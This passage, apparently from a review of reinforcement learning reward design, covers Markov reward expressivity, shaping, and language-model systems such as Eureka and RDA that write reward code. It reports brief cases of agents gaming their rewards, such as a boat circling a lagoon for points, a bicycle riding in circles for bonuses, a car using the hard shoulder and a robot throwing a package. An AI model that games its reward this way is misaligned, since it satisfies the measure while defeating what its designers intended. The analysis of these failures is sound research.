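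To see how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that expressed them, and the failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the failures aren't limited to a few contrived cases. But people don't choose goals at random, so we can't tell from this experiment how often a real request would fail.

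The algorithm also needs a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. Someone who had both would have little need to train an agent, so the algorithm is more useful for showing what a reward can express than for writing one.

### Five conditions on what a person wants

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues asked which goals a Markov reward can express. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of what the agent observes and does) and between gambles over histories. A matching Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

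| Condition | What it demands | A wish that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A verdict on any two outcomes, even if the verdict is "equally good" | Wanting both justice and mercy, with no view on how they compare |
| Transitivity | No going round in circles | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for apple or chocolate to one for banana or chocolate | "Earn what you can, but be at most ten minutes late on average" |
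| Continuity | For any good, middling and bad outcome, some odds at which a gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one | "Accept no risk of a crash, however small" |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event may shrink the difference between two futures by a factor that belongs to that event, but may not reverse it | "Use the same language at both doors" |

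The lateness rule breaks independence. Suppose a courier can follow a careful plan that is always on time and earns 50, or a fast one that is 15 minutes late and earns 100. The careful plan is better because the fast one breaks the rule. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides between the chosen plan and a quiet day, which is on time and earns 20. The careful plan now averages 35. The fast plan averages 60 and is 7.5 minutes late on average, which the rule allows, so it is now better, even though the same quiet day was mixed into both.

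The first four conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. On their own they guarantee that every history h has a value u(h), and that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average value. That already gives a reward of sorts, since one can pay the agent at each step for the increase in u. But working out the payment may require the whole history. The fifth condition removes that need, because it makes the value of a history split up step by step:

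u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is a single step, t·h is the history that begins with t and continues with h, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary between steps. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

The formula can't represent what the owner wants at the two doors. If the same step t comes before two different futures, the formula multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), which is never negative, so a preference can shrink or vanish but can't reverse. The owner's preference does reverse, because they want English at the west door after an English greeting at the east door, but French after a French greeting.

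The reward hypothesis is therefore true of goals that meet all five conditions and false of the rest. Bowling and colleagues call the first four rationality axioms, and circular preferences are indeed hard to act on. They add the fifth separately, and a person can break it without being irrational. The robot's owner breaks it only because the state doesn't contain what the owner cares about.

### Sharing sweets, avoiding gambles and getting home

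The five conditions are awkward to check for a particular request. Skalse and Abate give more direct tests for three common kinds of goal. They, too, count a goal as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies correctly.

A single Markov reward cannot express some goals that combine several aims. One example is "Share out the sweets so that neither child feels left out", if the result is judged by the child who gets less. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace several only when the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. With ten sweets and equal weights, giving all ten to one child scores the same as giving five to each. With unequal weights, the best policy gives all ten to the child with the larger weight.

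Attitudes to risk cause a different problem. Someone who says "Invest my savings, but don't gamble with them" would prefer a sure 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference with a curve that flattens out as the total grows, such as the square root. √5 is about 2.24, while half of √11 is about 1.66, so the sure 5 points score higher. But the curve applies to the total, while a reward arrives step by step. Going from 0 points to 1 adds 1 to the square root, but going from 99 to 100 adds only 0.05, so the right reward for the same action depends on what the agent has already collected. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount rates of 0.5 or more, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the return across all conceivable runs. It can only rescale the return or shift it by a constant. In a particular environment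 where many runs are impossible, a reward that reproduces the curve may exist, but the designer would need to know the environment in detail to write it.

Skalse and Abate's third kind of goal concerns what could happen as well as what does, as in "Explore the old town, but always be able to get back to the station." A robot can obey this perfectly and never go back. In any one town, an ordinary reward can express the instruction, for example by penalising every street from which there is no way back. But no single reward works in every town, because the streets to penalise change with the map. Skalse and Abate object that listing these streets by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant for environments that nobody has mapped. Abel and colleagues found that some simpler tasks also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works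 in all of them.

### What the repairs cost

Memory also helps in cases other than the two doors. A robot that counts the sweets can be given the smaller child's total as its reward at the end of the day, and an investor that tracks its winnings can be rewarded with the increase in their square root. The designer doesn't always have to work out what to remember, because *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that takes rewards written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and adds the necessary memory to the state. But memory doesn't help with the courier's rule, because the rule limits an average over many days, and one day's history can't show whether the courier is keeping to it.

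A *reward machine* keeps the added memory small. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them when certain events occur. In the paper's example, an office robot has to fetch coffee and deliver it to the office without stepping on the decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state, in which reaching the office earns nothing. Picking up coffee moves it to a "has coffee" state, in which reaching the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The reward for reaching the office depends on whether the robot has already picked up coffee, but it is Markov once the agent's state includes the machine's state.

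The agent then has to learn what to do in every combination of square and machine state, so 100 squares and a machine with 4 states make 400 situations. Toro Icarte and colleagues speed this up by having the agent learn about several machine states from each step. If it wanders into the office without coffee, it also works out the reward it would have received with coffee, and so learns the way there in advance. Someone must still write the detector that recognises each event, and a mistake there puts the machine in the wrong state. The machine has finitely many states, so it can't count without limit. It also can't represent a reward that varies at random, but *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) introduces a more general version that can.

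Another option is to use several numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) uses several rewards and accepts a policy if each return reaches a minimum level. This also works for the reception robot, with no memory. The English greetings at the east door and the French greetings at the west door total 5 under both acceptable policies, and 10 or 0 under the mixed ones. One reward gives +1 for each of these greetings, with a minimum return of 2, and the other gives −1 for each, with a minimum return of −8, so only the acceptable policies meet both minimums.

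Miura proves that this works for any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. But it may take as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and it only sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable. A full ranking can take even more rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) shows that a set of rewards reaches its full expressive power only when it has one reward for every combination of state, action and next state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is ten million rewards.

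The rule about crashes needs only two numbers. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity condition and keeps the others. The result is a ranked list of rewards, where a lower one matters only if the higher ones are tied. For a single outcome so bad that no chance of it is acceptable, the list has two entries: the probability of avoiding it, and the expected reward if the agent avoids it. The best policy still needs no memory or randomness, whereas limits on averages can require an agent to randomise.

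People seldom want such a strict ranking. A delivery van designed to put even the smallest reduction in crash risk above everything else would never leave the depot. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice, and that ranked rewards remain hard to optimise.

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. Reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two can't. Markov rewards have remained the standard largely because they suit existing algorithms, as Abel and Ho point out.

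Most systems that learn a reward from people's judgements also assume that a Markov reward can represent what those people want. Abel and colleagues' algorithm reports when no such reward exists. A system that fits a reward to data will usually produce a reward anyway, and the number itself doesn't show that it fails to represent the goal.

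## The evaluation and the training reward are two different functions

Even when a single number can express the goal, a designer may get better results by training on a different one. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) explains this by comparison with evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but an animal learns from things like food, pain and the pleasure of exploring, because these rewards helped its ancestors reproduce. A count of its offspring would come far too late to be useful for learning.

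### The reward design problem

Singh and his co-authors turned this comparison into what later papers call the *reward design problem*. It has four parts:

- an environment, or a range of environments, in which the agent has to do well;
- a space of candidate rewards R;
- a learning algorithm, which changes the agent's behaviour to increase whichever R it receives;
- a fitness function F, which scores the result.

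The task is to find the reward that leads to the highest fitness:

best R = argmax over R of ( average of F(h) )

Here h is the whole history of an agent that learns in the environment using the training reward R. F serves as the ground-truth evaluation, and the learning algorithm never receives it. In this version, F scores everything the agent does while learning, including its early mistakes. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses an F that scores only the trained policy. The designer can't look inside F but can submit a policy and receive its score.

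In one of the 2009 experiments, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four connected rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their positions varied between environments. F rose by 1 for each step on which the agent was not hungry. A meal removed hunger for only one step, so F effectively counted meals. Drinking did not raise F, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after each drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step.

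Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one differed from F:

| Agent's condition | Added to F | Best R |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry almost all the time, so the first two rows matter most. They amount to a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, although F does not depend on thirst. The researchers also found the best reward that had one value for being fed and another for everything else. Every reward that beat that one penalised thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. With some rewards, the agent spent far more time not thirsty but ate too rarely.

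An agent rewarded only for meals could eventually have discovered that water leads to food. The need for water was the same in every environment, so the designer could build it into the reward with the thirst penalty and leave the agent to learn where the food and water were. Someone who read this R as what the designer wanted would wrongly conclude that the designer cared about thirst, so inverse reward design would have to account for the learner's limits here.

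The researchers could try every candidate because their world was tiny. Most designers work by hand. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error.

### Sparse, slow and expensive evaluations

A *sparse* reward is zero in most situations. If a robot has to make 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row before it receives any reward, random behaviour will succeed about once in a million attempts, and until then the robot has nothing to learn from. A *dense* reward gives feedback at most steps, but the feedback may not be useful. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward of −1 at every step until the agent reaches its goal, which penalises right and wrong turns equally. Gupta and colleagues consider a training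 reward good if it matches the designer's goal and quickly indicates which action is best.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes another grid experiment, in which the evaluation, F, was extremely sparse. The food was in two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so F stayed at zero whatever the agent did. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the empty period opening boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best reward based only on eating still had to learn then that boxes were worth opening.

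In chess, a reward for winning arrives once per game. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, suggests that also rewarding the program for taking the opponent's queen might help. This seems to contradict Sutton and Barto's advice to reward a chess program only for winning. The danger they warned of is real, but a designer who keeps F separate from the training reward can check for it by counting wins. If the queen bonus produces more wins, it is a good training reward, even though taking queens is not the goal.

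F may also be too slow or expensive to use at every step. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated robot that learned to press a button, with a million training steps for each candidate reward. A person judging one step per second would need more than eleven days per candidate. Scoring only the finished policy takes less time, but as Ma and colleagues point out, a single score at the end doesn't show which part of the reward to change.

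### Learners with limits

Even if F is easy to obtain at every step, training on a different reward may still help. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that this is because of the agent's limits. An ideal agent given F as its reward would already maximise F, so no other reward could improve on it. Real agents are *bounded*, meaning they have limited time, memory or foresight, and a different reward can partly make up for these limits.

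Their first test used a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another. F was the number of worms eaten. The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and the worm could be up to eight steps away. If the bird planned fewer steps than that, often none of its plans reached the worm, so it had no reason to prefer one move to another. The researchers added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same situation, which made it search systematically.

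The bonus made no difference to a bird that didn't plan, since it moved at random whatever the reward, or to one that looked eight or more steps ahead, since it could find the worm without help. For birds in between, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as looking two more steps ahead.

In a second test, the bird could plan ahead without limit but could see the worm only when on the same square. It also couldn't remember which corridors it had just searched.

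| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on F | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
| Moving at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Trained on the best R | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Able to remember where it had looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird that received F as its reward did far worse than one that moved at random. It tended to get stuck, repeatedly returning to a place it had already searched, because it couldn't use the fact that the place had been empty. The best R gave nearly seven times as much weight to trying neglected actions as to eating. With that reward, the bird ate about two thirds as much as a bird with a proper memory.

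Sorg's thesis adds a case in which the limit is time. An agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm across the grid without eating it and use it to catch a fish, worth 1. Fishing scores higher but takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes of between 1,000 and 50,000 steps. When the agent had between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best R rewarded eating worms and heavily penalised eating fish, the reverse of what the designer valued. The agent had time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best R rewarded fish and penalised worms. Agents trained on F, even with the most helpful constant added to every reward, didn't switch to fishing until about 40,000 steps.

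These environments are small, and the researchers built most of them to expose a particular weakness, so the results don't show how often a separate reward is worth the effort. There is some evidence that such a reward can carry over to another setting. Sorg gave one agent a penalty for entering places where its predictions tended to fail. He tuned the weights in a world with a confusing dark room, then used them unchanged in a world with a strong fan. There the agent ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 when trained on F. With weights tuned for the second world, it ate only slightly more, 0.0806.

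### A bonus that cancels out

Adding extra rewards to guide learning is called *shaping*, and it can produce unintended behaviour. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with numbers. The bicycle starts three steps from the last square before the goal. Each of those steps loses 1 point, and the final step into the goal earns 100. There is no discounting. The designer then adds 3 points for every step closer, with no penalty for moving away. Suppose one lap is two steps closer and two steps back. The bicycle gains 6 points in bonuses and loses 4 for the steps, so its total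 grows by 2 with every lap for as long as it keeps circling.

A *potential-based* bonus avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which works like height on a hill. A move from s to s′ then earns

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. In the bicycle example γ is 1, and the potentials along the road are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 at the goal as well. A step closer still earns 3, but a step back now costs 3, so the bonuses for a lap sum to zero.

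| Route | No bonus | 3 points per step closer | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One lap, then the goal | 93 | 108 | 102 |
| Two laps, then the goal | 89 | 110 | 98 |

The potential-based bonus adds exactly 9 points to each route, so the direct ride remains the best. The same thing happens in general because the bonuses cancel in pairs. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted total is

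(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. Each later potential cancels in the same way, which after T steps leaves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), the discounted potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. In an endless run with γ below 1, the first term shrinks to zero. The agent can't change the second, which depends only on where the run began. If runs end, the designer must ensure that the final potential doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, usually by setting it to zero at the end of every run.

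The γ in the formula is needed for the bonuses to cancel. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the bicycle goes from a potential of 0 to one of 3 and back. The first step has a bonus of 2.7, and the second has a bonus of −3, which is −2.7 after discounting. Without the γ in the formula, the first bonus would be 3, and the round trip would give a net bonus of 0.3.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a potential-based bonus never changes which policies are optimal. Nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal, because the bonus shifts the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, no other kind of change preserves the optimal policies in every environment. A designer who knows the environment can safely make more changes, and *Invariance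 in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. The ideal Φ(s) is the best return the agent can achieve from s, but a designer who already knew that would have little need to train the agent. A rough estimate can still speed up learning. Klassen describes a grid on which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes the intended way 80 per cent of the time. The potential is therefore minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which gives −10 for a square eight steps away.

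### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee doesn't cover how long learning takes. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. Wiewiora (2011) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that giving a Q-learning agent a potential-based bonus has the same effect as adding Φ to its initial estimates and giving no bonus. The bonus is therefore a first guess, which experience gradually corrects. If the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

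Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in the direction that seems to raise the return, may gain even less from a potential-based bonus. Gupta and colleagues prove that the bonus leaves the average adjustment unchanged and can make individual adjustments noisier. The original theorem also assumes a fixed potential, whereas Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that many current systems alter the extra reward during training.

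The theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, but a bounded agent may never reach that policy. The rewards that helped Sorg's agents most were meant to change it, for example by penalising fish when there was too little time to benefit from them. Sorg also found agents for which the best potential-based reward was worse than some other reward. A designer may therefore have to give up the guarantee to help the agent. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has used simpler bonuses without the guarantee.

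Finally, the theorem preserves whatever the original reward favoured. If OpenAI's researchers had supplemented the CoastRunners score with a potential-based bonus for progress round the course, circling in the lagoon would still have scored higher than finishing the race.

### Three gaps

When a trained system does something its designer didn't want, the fault may lie in the reward, the learning or the evaluation. The *reward gap* is the difference between the training reward, R, and the evaluation function, F. It matters when behaviour that raises R fails to raise F. The *learning gap* is the difference between what the system does and what would earn the most R. The *evaluation gap* is the difference between F and the intended goal.

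| Gap | What the designer sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | R is high and F is low | The bicycle collects bonuses and never arrives |
| Learning gap | R is low, although other behaviour would earn more | The bird with no memory goes back to an empty corridor |
| Evaluation gap | R and F are both high | The boat in the lagoon beats human scores |

A designer can find a reward gap by measuring the evaluation F during training and looking for the point where the training reward R keeps rising but F does not. The two formulas don't have to match for training to work, since the thirst penalty raised F without being part of it.

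If F is low, the designer can use R to score behaviour known to be good. If that behaviour gets more reward than the system's behaviour, R ranks the two correctly and the learner has failed to find the better one. GPT-5-mini's looping in the miniature boat race was a failure of this kind, because proper laps earned more reward. If the good behaviour gets less reward than the system's, the fault is in R.

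Neither check would reveal an evaluation gap. In CoastRunners, R and F were the same score, so they could not disagree. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car that uses the hard shoulder because nobody told it not to. Suppose F is 100 points for arriving safely, minus one for every minute on the road. A car that stays in its lane through heavy traffic takes 30 minutes and scores 70, while a car on the shoulder takes 20 minutes and scores 80. The behaviour the owner would forbid therefore scores higher. A designer who searches for the reward with the highest F will choose one that teaches the car to use the shoulder, and a more capable learner will only learn this sooner.

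Putting the instruction into F doesn't solve this. *RDA* (2026) defines the reward design problem with a score for how well the system's behaviour matches an instruction. But "Drive me to the station" doesn't mention the shoulder, so a score based on those words can miss it too. Finding an evaluation gap requires evidence from outside F, such as a second measurement or a person who watches what the system does. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched recordings of simulated humanoid robots with high benchmark scores for walking and crawling, and judged every one unnatural.

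## Turning a task description into reward code

Engineers usually write a reward by hand, train a policy on it, look at the result and change the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed the 24 practitioners behind the earlier figure of 92 per cent for trial and error. Ma and colleagues, who built the reward-writing system Eureka, cite the same survey for a second figure: 89 per cent called their rewards suboptimal. (No whole number of people out of 24 comes to 89 per cent, so some presumably skipped that question.)

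Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward for a version of the food-and-water grid from 2009. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Of the final rewards, 83 per cent favoured the right behaviour when the food and water lay in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent did when they lay in opposite corners. All but one of the participants were students, so experienced designers might do better, but few real tasks can be specified with only four reward values.

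Most participants rated each condition by how good it seemed. One chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink for ever and never eat, even though the ranking looks sensible. Rewards add up over a run, so a hungry agent that stays beside the water collects 0.3 points a step, whereas a trip to distant food risks a long walk back at −1 a step. Another participant described this problem aloud and still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, which failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

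A reward can also suit one learner and fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards, once with a discount rate of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings of the rewards were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). With one reward, the agent was not hungry for about 12,600 of its 400,000 training steps at the higher discount rate and about 94,300 at the lower one. Trial and error therefore tends to produce a reward that fits the algorithm the designer used. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with a workable one, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

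### The automated loop

A language model can do the guessing instead. Most systems of this kind repeat five steps:

1. A language model reads the task description and the environment's code, without any reward that came with it, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs.
2. The system throws out programs that don't run.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each remaining candidate.
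4. The system scores the policies.
5. The language model receives the best reward and a report on how its training went, and writes the next batch.

In one round for the button-pressing robot in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the language model wrote eight rewards from the same description. The best produced a policy that pressed the button in 89 per cent of trials, and the worst produced one that never did.

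Eureka set the pattern in 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the reward code. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate programs in each of five rounds, and Eureka used F to score every trained policy. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, generating up to 400 rewards. Many of the programs crashed, but in every environment at least one of the 16 in the first round ran.

Eureka's rewards are sums of parts, and the report in the last step lists how the value of each part, and of F, changed during training. The prompt includes advice to rescale, rewrite or drop any part that hardly changed. When Ma and colleagues cut the report down to the F scores alone, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

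They print one reward, for a robot hand that turns an object, together with later changes. Leaving out details, it went from

R = exp(−20·e) + d

to

R = 0.5·exp(−30·e) + 0.3·exp(−10·d) − 0.2·p

Here e measures how far the object is from its target orientation, d is its distance from the nearest fingertip, and p is a penalty on spinning. The first version gave more reward when the object was further from the fingers, which looks like a mistake, and the revision reversed this. The penalty is also odd, because it shrinks as the object spins faster. It applies above a speed of 0.5 and equals exp(−5 × the excess), so it is almost 1 just above that speed and less than 0.01 at a speed of 1.5. Someone who read only its label in the code, "angular velocity penalty", would expect it to grow with speed. Eureka keeps the rewards whose policies score well on F, without testing whether each term does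 what its name suggests.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards on 29 simulated tasks with those written by the tasks' designers. Eureka did at least as well on 24 of them, or 83 per cent, and the average improvement was 52 per cent. The human rewards had an advantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them, but Eureka could try hundreds of candidates against the same F used in the final comparison. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively but still did much better.

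Newer systems mostly change how the search uses its earlier attempts. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that rewrites the whole reward every round can lose a part that worked. Its system keeps a pool of named parts and builds each reward as a weighted sum of them. The weights depend partly on the language model's opinion and partly on how closely each part's value rose and fell with performance during training. If every new version does clearly worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the earlier pool. It still uses F to decide which parts to keep. On 17 tasks, it beat Eureka and another rival by 25.2 per cent in locomotion and 6.6 per cent in manipulation.

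### The description and the score

Eureka's search therefore gets information about the goal from both the description and F, which people had written beforehand. Ma and colleagues list the two side by side for every task, and they don't always match.

| Task | Description | Success according to F |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Hold a kettle and a bucket, and pour the water from one into the other | The spout is within 0.05 of the bucket |
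| Cup | Hold and swing a cup with both hands | The cup is within about 45 degrees of a target angle |
| "DoorOpenInward" | Close an open door | The door-handle distance is more than 0.5 |

A policy could pass the kettle test without pouring anything. The door task's description seems to contain a mistake, since the task's name and F both imply that the hands have to open the door. A reward written faithfully from the description would teach them to shut it, and would fail. A search that can query F might find the error, but only because somebody had already written down the goal in another form.

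Ma and colleagues accept that F may miss what people want. In one experiment the task was to make a humanoid run, and F measured only how much ground it covered. They replaced the automatic report with a person's written comments on the running style. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting gait to that of the best F-guided policy, although the preferred gait was a little slower.

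### Searching without F

Some goals have no F to query, so something else has to rank the policies. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Michel Ma (not the Ma of Eureka), Subramanian and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why F may be unavailable. Success may be too vague or complicated to define as a number, or the only reliable score may come from human experts, who are too expensive to consult for every candidate.

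*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that splits the instruction into subtasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, which can interpret images, uses recordings of each trained policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. RDA selects the policy with the highest average score and uses the explanations to guide the next revision of the reward code.

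In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka received the same instruction but ranked its candidates by success rate, and its robot threw the package. An early RDA robot leaned on the package with its torso. GPT-5 scored the contact subtask 0.5, commenting that the robot did not have both hands firmly on the package. The revised reward multiplied the reward for pushing forward by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so a robot with one hand at 0.8 and the other at 0 got no reward for moving the package.

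From early in the search, RDA's robot delivered the package every time, but its score for following the instruction was then only 0.30. By the last round that score had risen to 0.68, against 0.28 for Eureka. Over four humanoid tasks RDA averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, though Eureka's success rate was slightly higher. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks the scores were close, at 0.95 for RDA and 0.87 for Eureka. But another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, produced these scores by watching videos. RDA's whole search had optimised for the scores of a similar judge, so the comparison probably favours RDA.

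Michel Ma's team used preferences between trained agents to develop rewards for the video game Gran Turismo 7. The goal was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of agents, using video and driving data. A Bradley–Terry model turned these comparisons into a strength rating for each agent, and one of the researchers wrote comments on the top-rated agent for the next round.

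Michel Ma and colleagues still needed numbers to test the finished agents' sportsmanship, so they measured time spent touching other cars and time spent off the track. They based the limits on GT Sophy, a champion-level agent whose reward experts had refined by hand. All ten searches that used one person's comments on four agents produced an agent within the limits, and three of those agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten searches stayed within the limits.

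Given both the driving data and the video, GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges on 74 per cent of the pairs, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other (79 per cent). It agreed on 71 per cent with the data alone and 63 per cent with the video alone. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The human judges had only the video.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) addresses goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as a particular gait. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, but a four-legged robot rewarded for moving forward may instead learn to pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs. The user describes the desired behaviour in words, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the feedback during the search by commenting on videos of the robot's attempts. The system keeps every attempt in a tree, so it can return to an earlier reward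 when later changes make things worse. On three gaits, removing the tree reduced the average rating from 3.98 to 2.80 out of 5.

People judged only the finished policies. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT's version in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, depending on the gait, and the low end amounts to no preference. The ratings out of 5 came from three other video models and can be badly wrong. ROOT's trot received 4.67 from these models and 86.8 per cent on a test based on the simulator's measurements. A trot from Language to Rewards, an older method that fills in reward templates, received 4.61 and 9.8 per cent. The test multiplies scores for staying upright, speed, foot contact and smoothness, so a robot can fail it with its legs moving in roughly the right order, but the video models' ratings still barely distinguished the two trots.

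### Six methods under the same conditions

Each team tested its system with its own tasks, language model and training budget, so readers can't compare their results directly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs such methods in a common framework. The researchers reimplemented 14 published methods and compared six of them on 21 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, except those using CARD, which trains far fewer.

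The tasks came from four collections. Meta-World has a robot arm that does things like opening drawers, and MuJoCo has simple simulated bodies that run, hop or reach. Assistax has a care robot that feeds a patient or scratches an itch, and HumanoidBench has a humanoid that walks and crawls. Every task comes with a *reference reward*, written by hand by the task's makers. The language model was never given this reward, but most of the methods used it, or a success test, to rank the policies. Of the six methods, only RDA ranked them without either.

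REvolve, which evolves new rewards from several separate populations of old ones, did best in every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. No other method consistently beat the rest by a clear margin. CARD used about a tenth of the training and did worse, but by less than that would suggest. Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because most rewards were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

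The searches did not work by rediscovering the reference reward. The researchers measured how far the rewards they found were from the reference, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards favour the same behaviour and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On Meta-World, rewards from three of the methods they measured stayed at about 0.2, and five rounds of revision moved them slightly further from the reference. Rewards closer to the reference did not produce better policies.

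The researchers then took 30 design choices, some from published methods and some of their own, and switched each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD where it applied. Four clearly helped:

- evaluating the policy from the point in training when its return under its own reward was highest;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation.

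The other 26, including many of the researchers' own ideas, had small or uncertain effects. Some of the four apparent effects may also be due to chance, since 30 comparisons at 95 per cent confidence would produce one or two even if none of the choices did anything.

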